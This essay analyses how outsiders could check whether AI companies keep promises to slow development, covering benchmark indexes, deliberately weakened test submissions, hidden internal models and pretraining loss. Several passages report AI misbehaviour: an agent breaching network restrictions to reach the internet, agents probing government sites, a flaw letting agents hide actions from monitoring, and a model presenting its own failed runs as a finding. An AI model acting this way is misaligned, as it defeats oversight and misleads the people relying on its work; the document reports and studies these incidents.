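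Epoch AI's index draws on dozens of benchmarks, which gives some protection against selective reporting. Some of its data comes from companies' own announcements, and Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may choose favorable results to report. It therefore also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, and includes these results whether they are good or bad. The four-benchmark minimum also keeps one lucky score from putting a model at the top.

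These measures should also work against a company that announced only its bad results, as long as outsiders can use the model. Epoch AI says that developers can still train specifically for certain benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to do this more aggressively. The gap between open-weight models and the leading closed ones may therefore be larger than the index shows.

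Combining many tests could also expose a company that lowered its scores on only some of them. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve showing the expected score for a model at any level of the index. Suppose a model's results in mathematics and programming fit an index score of 165, but it does only as well on hacking tests as a typical model at 150. That gap equals about a year of progress at the recent rate, and a rival could reasonably ask the company to explain it. To avoid this, the company would have to lower all the scores together, by amounts that fit the curves.

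Nobody appears to have tested how well such a check would work, and there are reasons to expect only modest results. Models that haven't been held back also have uneven scores. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra was six points better at mathematics than at software engineering, with no suggestion that OpenAI had held it back. A company could probably hide a gap of that size in one subject, equal to about five months of progress, without its model looking unusual. Scores close to 0% or 100% can't reveal such a gap either, and Epoch AI doesn't calculate a score for a single subject unless a model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in it.

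How easily a company could keep its scores consistent depends on how it lowers them:

- **Training a model to fail certain tests** is the hardest to keep consistent, because the company has to decide how far to lower each score and then achieve it. Every new benchmark could give it away.
- **Cutting the computing budget** affects some tests more than others, as AISI found. A cut should lower scores on long tasks and leave short questions almost unchanged. An honest model might have the same pattern, but testers who noticed it could repeat the long tasks with a larger budget.
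- **Submitting a weaker model** requires no effort to keep the scores consistent. An earlier checkpoint has the scores of a real model because it is one, and it could take a hundred tests without producing a contradiction.

Running many tests therefore works best against the most elaborate deception but doesn't help against the simplest. A company would probably choose the simplest, unless testers could confirm in some other way that they had its best model.

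### Whether the index tracks useful work

Even an honestly reported score may be weak evidence of what a model can do outside a test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, they set the difficulty to distinguish between AI models rather than to match human work, and developers sometimes train for the tests. Hong and colleagues therefore gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and analyzing data. People graded the results against lists of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand that task over to the model.

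Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65% in the October round, which tested six models on 11 tasks. Hong and colleagues count this score as failure because an employee who submitted such work would have to revise or redo it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these missing answers as a major finding about the models.

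In November, Hong tested the successors of both models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index, but on the hand-graded work Fable 5.2 scored 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65%. A rival would have judged the two companies level if it used the index, and Anthropic clearly ahead if it used the graded work.

The two measures also show different rates of progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gained about five points on the index, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate, while its average on the graded work stayed at 65%. Someone who looked only at the graded work might have concluded that OpenAI had stopped improving its models, although the newer model was better by most other measures.

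The graded work is probably closer to what companies and governments care about, but it isn't precise enough to settle the question. There are so few tasks that large differences between the models on just two of them could account for the whole 17-point gap. An average can also stay flat while a model improves at one kind of work and gets worse at another. Hand grading is slow, so testers can't easily add hundreds of tasks or repeat each one many times.

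It also doesn't protect against a company that submits a weaker model, because that model would do worse at real work too. Epoch AI has a separate benchmark for AI research, InnovationEval. Stewart said in October that frontier models couldn't yet automate such research, but this finding applies only to the models Epoch AI had been able to test.

Real use can provide evidence of a model's abilities that doesn't depend on any scoring scale. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making basic charts from their set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Anthropic could hardly deny that its model can make basic charts, whatever score it chose to publish.

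## Which models are tested, and how late the results arrive

Epoch AI and nearly everyone else who publishes scores can test only the models they have access to, so public results mostly cover models that companies have released. A rival checking whether a company has slowed down needs to know at least as much about its unreleased models, because the company's researchers may be using them to build the next generation.

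### Stronger models behind the released ones

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (on the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index. The proof is good evidence that Anthropic has a stronger model in-house, but it doesn't show how much stronger, because Anthropic may have spent far more computing on the problem than a customer would pay for.

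OpenAI has held back a model too. On September 28, it said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wasn't satisfied with the safeguards against unauthorized behavior. Anyone who relied on public scores that week would have thought GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's latest model. Delaying the release only delayed customers' access. OpenAI could still study the model and build on it, although Beaumont presented the delay as part of the company's effort to slow the technology down.

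The gap between training and release varies a lot. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the index rises about 8 points in seven months. There is no good estimate of the usual gap today, partly because companies have no standard way of reporting on the models they use internally (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

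The gap may also grow. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy pointed out that a company could use the models to speed up its own work. Others thought that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting would bring the models into the open. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that economic and strategic incentives could rapidly increase the number of systems that companies use only in-house.

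Claude Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for it, including a large jump in hacking ability, while restricting access to the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used the model widely late in its development and that those using it were on average four times as productive. But Anthropic chose what to publish and when, and outsiders could not check the results, apart from a few testers with special access, such as AISI. Anthropic also had made no promise to rivals that high scores would have put in doubt.

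### How training can continue while public scores stand still

A company can hide its progress while still releasing models. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained to imitate its answers). The researcher gave ordinary business reasons: the large model costs too much to run for customers, and a competitor with access to it could distill it too.

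Suppose a company promises to slow down when its best internal model and its best product both score 170 on the index. It keeps improving the internal model by 14 points a year. Every few months it distills the latest version into a new product and makes sure the product scores only slightly higher than the last one. After a year, the internal model is at 184 and the product is at 171. The published scores are all accurate, but an outsider would conclude from them that the company had cut its pace by more than 90%.

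Rivals might still detect the company's progress by watching prices and speed as well as scores, because distillation should make its products cheaper to run at the same score. However, the company could leave its prices unchanged and keep the savings as profit.

Competition normally limits this kind of concealment because customers leave for rivals with better models. A pacing agreement weakens that pressure. If all the leading companies have promised slower progress, a company whose products stop improving loses few customers and can cite the agreement as the reason.

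Agreements that delay releases instead of training would make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between public and internal models makes capabilities more likely to outpace society's ability to understand and react to them. Anthropic's 14-day promise is better designed in this respect, because it restricts research use of a new model but not its sale.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report how their internal models score on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research. They would report after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would also report what share of their internal computing goes to these models, how the models differ from those on sale, and how long they work without human direction. If publishing the details would reveal business plans or push rivals to speed up, a company could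 instead give them to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality.

Regular reports would put a known limit on the delay, and a 90-day delay corresponds to about 3.5 index points. The choice of tests is less convincing. OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-Bench Pro, one of the two suggested benchmarks, and Charnock and colleagues note that both may be close to saturation. The company would also run the tests itself, so it could understate these scores as easily as any others.

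### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state a summary of these assessments every quarter. In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply with the AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the Code requires signatories to report how they have used each model and how they expect to use it, including for developing or evaluating other models. Charnock and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what a company must disclose or make public about its internal models.

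*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists more gaps. The California summaries are confidential and don't include the underlying test data. SB 53 doesn't define key terms such as "extensively", or say which changes to a model require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries. The state has no independent way to check what a company tells it. The law does protect certain employees who report wrongdoing, and it requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

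The European rules appear to apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems that serve only scientific research and development. But the detailed model report is due when the company places a model on the market, and the main document for a model used only internally is a general safety framework. The company must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, though Kwon and Casper note that the company decides what counts as material. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but also requires developers to register, which identifies them to the state without disclosing what models they have.

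Companies have written documents to comply with these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models the company deploys externally, but covers internal models only in some cases.

None of these laws requires a company to publish capability scores for an internal model. They also cover catastrophic risk, not the pace of development, so a company could double its rate of progress and still comply. A regulator that receives the quarterly summaries might notice a new model within three months, but rivals never see those summaries.

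### From a training run to a trend line

GPT-6 Astra shows how long a gain can take to become public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the earliest known date, August 7, when the company determined that Astra might have reached "critical" hacking ability, the top level on its own danger scale. OpenAI then began to require monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, even outside training and testing, which suggests that employees were already using it for other work. The date the ability first appeared in training is not public.

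OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that it had concluded from further tests that Astra met the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. A limited group of organizations got access first, and subscribers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Outsiders could then run their own tests.

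| Step | Date for Astra | Days after August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The ability appears in training | Before August 7, exact date unknown | |
| OpenAI sees early evidence and monitors all use with tools | August 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI tells the public about the evidence | August 18 | 11 |
| OpenAI says further tests support the finding | September 1 | 25 |
| The first customers get access | September 3 | 27 |
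| Epoch AI lists the model at 169 | By November 11 | 96 |
| The model counts toward a published trend | Not in the line fitted to records up to June 2026 | |

The release came just under four weeks after the first warning, compared with seven months for GPT-4. More time passed after the release while outsiders collected and revised their results. The period before August 7 could be longer than either of these, and outsiders know least about it. They know the August dates only because Astra seemed dangerous enough for OpenAI to explain itself. For a less alarming model, the release would probably be the first date they could find.

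Detecting a change of pace takes longer still, because one new score doesn't establish a trend. An observer has to wait for several more models, each of which goes through the same steps.

### Tests that stop registering gains

Once a test is saturated, meaning that models score near its maximum, further gains may not show up in scores. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a model must work out the rule that transforms colored grids from a few examples, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). A later model can improve on that score by at most 4.2 points.

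On the S-curve behind Epoch AI's index, progress is hard to see near the top. With a slope of 1, a one-unit improvement takes a model from 50% to 73% on a test, but it takes a model at 95.8% to only 98.4%. A developer that had halved its pace would reach 62% or 97.4% instead, so it would trail the faster developer by 11 points in the middle of the scale but by only one point near the top. The curve is equally flat at the bottom. A one-unit improvement would have taken o3 from 3% to about 8%, so a new, very hard test can also hide a difference in pace.

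Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, made it look as though OpenAI's progress had almost stopped between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, during one of the fastest periods on record. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), traces the test's history. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% a year later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93%. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI gained 1.5 points on MMLU but 9 on Epoch AI's index, from 128.3 to 137.4, which is nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate.

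Dangerous-capability evaluations saturate as well. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing programs that exploit software flaws, so its successors cannot score higher on that test.

As METR's time horizon saturates, its margin of error widens instead of the score flattening. When a model solves the hardest tasks, testers have no harder ones to show where its ability ends. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or about 3.7 doublings. Lee puts the doubling time at six or seven months, so the interval covers roughly two years of progress. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours.

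Harder tests take time to build. METR hires programmers to measure how long each task takes a person, and the hardest tasks in the set Lee described take about 30 hours. Timing one person on a 160-hour task would take four weeks of full-time work and, by Lee's calculation, cost at least $8,000. He doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to it. Testers would need a range of such tasks and would have to check each one for faults.

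By then, the new test may not stay useful for long. ARC Prize launched the harder ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, ten months after the ARC-AGI-2 paper, and by September GPT-6 Astra had nearly reached the maximum score in its adapted setup. A pacing agreement of a year or two could therefore outlast the tests its members first chose. The members would need replacements ready before those tests saturated, or they would be unable to track one another's progress until new ones were available.

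### When outsiders learned about the acceleration of 2024

The best documented change of pace in AI so far is a speedup. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The data published with this finding include Gemini 3 Flash, which came out on December 17, 2025, so unless Epoch AI added that model later, it published the finding at least 20 months after the change.

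Much of that delay arose because Ho and colleagues published the method behind the index only in 2025, so nobody could have used it to spot the change as it happened. Now that the index exists, a similar industry-wide speedup should be visible much sooner, within months if their simulations are a good guide. A slowdown at one company would take longer to spot because there are fewer models to judge by.

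The date of the acceleration is uncertain even in hindsight. Epoch AI connects the acceleration it dates to April 2024 with the rise of reasoning models, but the first of these in its data, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out five months later, on September 12. Epoch also notes that METR's time horizon shows an acceleration of only 40%, beginning in October 2024. Both measures show that AI progress sped up in 2024, but their dates for the change are six months apart and their estimates of its size differ by a factor of two. If a company had promised to slow down in April of that year, this kind of evidence couldn't have shown whether it started on time.

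### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. If it lost exactly eleven days of progress at 14 points a year, the pause lowered its future index scores by about 0.4 points. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a range from 149.0 to 157.0, a span nearly twenty times as large as that effect. Even the effect of a pause five times as long would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the scores.

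Nearly all the evidence for the pause comes from OpenAI's own statements. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions on September 20 and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision to halt development came hours after another disclosure, on Friday, September 25. If so, the other training runs may have stopped for only about six days, even though OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the whole pause from September 20.

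The end of the pause became public even later. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a rival could have believed that OpenAI's training was still paused. A company that had stopped its own training in response and waited for news would have stayed idle about twice as long as the pause lasted.

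One piece of evidence doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's word. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Reuters reports that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim that it was testing its security, but it doesn't show that training had stopped, since a company could do both at once.

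Outside assessors could eventually check such claims, but so far they have been examining other things. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, the two groups had not verified OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November, covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

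The September pause probably happened. OpenAI announced it while admitting an embarrassing failure, and many employees would have known if the announcement was false. But pauses can differ greatly in how much work they stop. OpenAI's previous pause, that summer, was a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In the same statement, OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The September pause was broader, but it also applied only to the most capable models, and OpenAI could have used the time to prepare its next experiments.

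Internal records would be much better evidence than scores. Under procedures that Fortune (2026) described in August, OpenAI's monitoring tools alert staff to worrying behavior, and staff must pause the training run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Logs would record both the order to pause and the drop in computing use, and someone with access to both records could date the pause to the hour.

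### Why honest restraint also shows up late

Delay makes it harder to detect that a company has broken a promise to slow down. It can also make a company that kept its promise appear to have broken it, because models it trained before slowing down will continue to come out at the old pace. By mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about five points higher on the index. The usual trend would have produced a gain of about three. Judging by scores alone, OpenAI sped up during the months in which it paused. Some of the work behind GPT-6.2 Astra probably predates the pause, since the company already had GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

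Suppose results always take six months to get from training to a published score. Two companies promise to halve their pace on January 1, but one of them continues at full pace. Until July, nobody can tell them apart by their scores. After that, the gap between them has to grow large enough to see, and if the full pace is 14 points a year, the gap is only 3.5 points after another six months. The honest company therefore has to wait about a year to prove that it slowed down, and nobody has good reason to accuse the other before then.

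This matters for the game that Axios described, in which each company holds back as long as its rivals do. The longer cheating goes unnoticed, the more a cheater gains. Let *T* be a company's payoff per quarter from racing while its rival holds back, *R* its payoff when both hold back, and *P* its payoff when both race. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next quarter compared with the present one, and suppose that the rival discovers the cheating after *d* quarters and then races forever. Holding back is at least as good as cheating only if:

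δ^*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With invented payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.9 when discovery takes one quarter, 0.53 when it takes six and 0.48 when it takes seven. Restraint therefore remains the better choice with a delay of 18 months, but not with one of 21. Different payoffs would change the limit, but a longer delay always makes cheating more attractive.

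Companies could agree to ignore scores from the first few months, which would protect honest members from false accusations but let the others keep advancing undetected during that time. It would be better for each company to register its existing checkpoints on the day of the promise. It could do this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that anyone with the file can recompute but that doesn't disclose its contents. If a strong model came out two months later, an inspector could check whether its fingerprint was on the list. A model that the company had trained further after registering it would no longer match, so the inspector would also need the training records to see how much of the work was new.

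## Two companies' figures: pretraining loss against capability scores

In late 2026, two companies published numbers that AI developers normally keep secret. On November 22, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly each model predicted unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use this number to set shared limits. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's losses too but argued that loss alone makes a poor limit. He also compared the losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

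Both companies included models they hadn't released. OpenAI's chart has one internal model. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's has three, from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic sells. A rival couldn't have learned this from public benchmarks.

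### How to calculate the loss

The tester takes a text that was not in the training data and has the model predict it one token at a time. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": after the first three words, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate". For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

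L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is their average, 0.77. A better model might give the same tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, for a loss of 0.65.

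Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity, and a limit on either also limits the other. In the first case, perplexity is about 2.15, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

A good predictor can also compress text, because a predictable token takes fewer bits to store. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens take about 1.43 million bits, and at 0.76 they take about 1.10 million.

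Measuring loss requires no tools, clever prompts or agent software. Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't improve its loss either, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports from Pachocki's essay. A tester therefore has far less room to make a model look weak through lack of effort than on a test like ARC-AGI-3. The developer can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before the model is released.

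### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. If so, progress in compression underlies progress in everything else, and a single number can track it. Loss on a fixed text also leaves less to dispute than benchmark scores, which lead to arguments about budgets, tools and faulty questions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

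Loss also has an advantage over counts of computing power, because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger machines. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, so a limit on computing set at that level would not have applied to them.

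OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured it on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

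He proposes that companies agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. The companies would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want companies to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. They recommend measuring ability by perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen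 to a company that broke the rules.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

1. **Comparison between companies is difficult.** OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one is not the same as 0.8 at the other.
2. **Loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on.** Nobody can read from a loss of 0.72 whether a model could help build a weapon.
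3. **It leaves out advances made after pretraining.**
4. **The floor is unknown.** Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss can't reach zero, but nobody knows how far it can fall.

Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily solve the first problem by making a shared test text. That would remove the biggest obstacle, but companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's method splits a file into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. Another company's method splits the same file into 900 longer tokens. If its model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 900, but the loss per token is 1.00. The second model looks worse by more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

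Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the industry, notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). An uncorrected change could hide real progress between those two models.

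### The same models on both scales

Anthropic built its internal index by adapting the program behind Epoch AI's public index. The internal index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the model data come from Epoch AI, but most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few results link the two groups of benchmarks, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Outsiders also can't recalculate Anthropic's scores.

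The Japanese site oaoage tabulated Kaplan's main examples in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The losses for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's test, and all the capability scores come from Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
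| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in pretraining loss and by 22 points in capability. OpenAI released them about eleven months apart, but a 22-point gain would take 19 months at the recent rate of 14 points a year reported by Epoch AI. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The three Sonnets gained 10 points over eight months with almost no change in loss. If OpenAI or Anthropic had promised during those months to slow down, and had offered its pretraining loss as proof, the company would have appeared to be making almost no progress.

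If companies had agreed in 2024 on a minimum loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but allowed o3, which scored higher, at 149.

That example weakens Pachocki's proposal less than it seems to, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4.5 to reason at length as it had trained o3. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, and scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to give some indication of how good a foundation a model provides, and Kaplan agrees that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. If reinforcement learning had added to GPT-4.5 the 22 points that separate GPT-4o from o3, the resulting model would have scored 159. Nobody has shown that the gains add up so simply, but a limit on loss could reasonably be meant to restrict how capable a model might become.

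However, this defense doesn't help much when checking whether a company has slowed down. The company can spend a year or more building on one pretrained model, and the pretraining loss won't change during that time.

### Kaplan's objections and his alternative

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out the contribution of reinforcement learning, a company can change the number through how it organizes training or formats the test, and a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever gets a high score from the grader, which can include cheating.

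According to oaoage, Kaplan would instead track several things together:

- the model's overall capability
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

He also offers to share data with OpenAI and others.

The third item is closest to what Amodei wants to slow down, but it is hard to measure because a company would have to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI. The first two depend on capability evaluations, so testers would again have to ask whether they had got the model's best performance. Kaplan's list covers more of what matters than loss does, but it lacks the main advantage of loss, which is that measuring loss takes little skill or effort.

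Mowshowitz makes two objections much like Kaplan's. He thinks that loss misses "at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining, and that differences in tokens, training data and methods make companies hard to compare. He still considers loss highly useful and doesn't mind if the numbers can't yet be compared between companies, because the path of one company's models matters most at first. On November 30, he complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative and called on it to publish its losses, which it did four days later.

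### Two different dates for the acceleration

Pachocki's figures also give outsiders a second record of OpenAI's progress, which differs sharply from the record in capability scores. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reads the same chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

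Capability scores began rising faster much earlier. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024. According to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, the acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, whose reasoning models put it ahead of the other companies. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, according to the same comment, but not until late 2025.

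From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's capabilities improved unusually fast while its pretraining loss barely changed, so an observer who relied on loss would have missed the speedup. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, but Epoch AI's index still showed no recent speedup as of August. Loss may have been the earlier sign this time, because a company has to finish pretraining a better base model before it can train that model further.

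The steep fall could also be partly an artifact. OpenAI admits that its sample is small. It also measures loss on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence for his view. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. But these were not OpenAI's models, and OpenAI may have shifted toward code more than their makers did.

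Loss doesn't convert into capability at a fixed rate. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points with a loss that was 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would bring a gain of about 56 points a year, four times Epoch AI's recent trend. No such gain has appeared on Epoch AI's index. The two models may differ in more than pretraining, and a single pair is a weak basis for any rate. But the mismatch is too large for a fall in loss to serve as a forecast of index points.

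It is also hard to date a change in pace using Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the company's estimates of a speedup around Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend line bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. A company that wanted to show a slowdown could similarly choose where the change starts, even if its scores were accurate.

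### How soon a slower pace would show in the loss

At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a company that halved its pace would be 0.039 behind its old trend after six months. Sampling error should be small by comparison. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, the error on the average over a million tokens is 1.5 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.0015. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the true error would be larger, but a tester can reduce it by using more text.

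The company's choice of model matters more. OpenAI released o3 after GPT-4.5, and o3's loss was 0.026 higher. OpenAI had chosen to sell a model with a weaker pretrained base and more training on top, and its ability to pretrain models had not declined. That difference in loss is two thirds of the gap an observer would be looking for. The observer would therefore need the loss of the company's best pretrained model, not just that of the latest model on sale.

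If loss were still falling at the old rate of 0.022 a year, halving that rate would leave loss only about 0.006 higher after six months than without the slowdown. That is as large as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss could help detect a slowdown now mainly because it has been falling so fast.

It would also give companies a definite limit to keep to. Pachocki expects new abilities to begin appearing at 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take less than five months at the recent rate, about nine months at half that rate, and almost three years at the old rate.

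### How much progress a limit would leave

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. The analysis covered 19 open-weight reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov used a formula to predict each model's score on Epoch AI's public index from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

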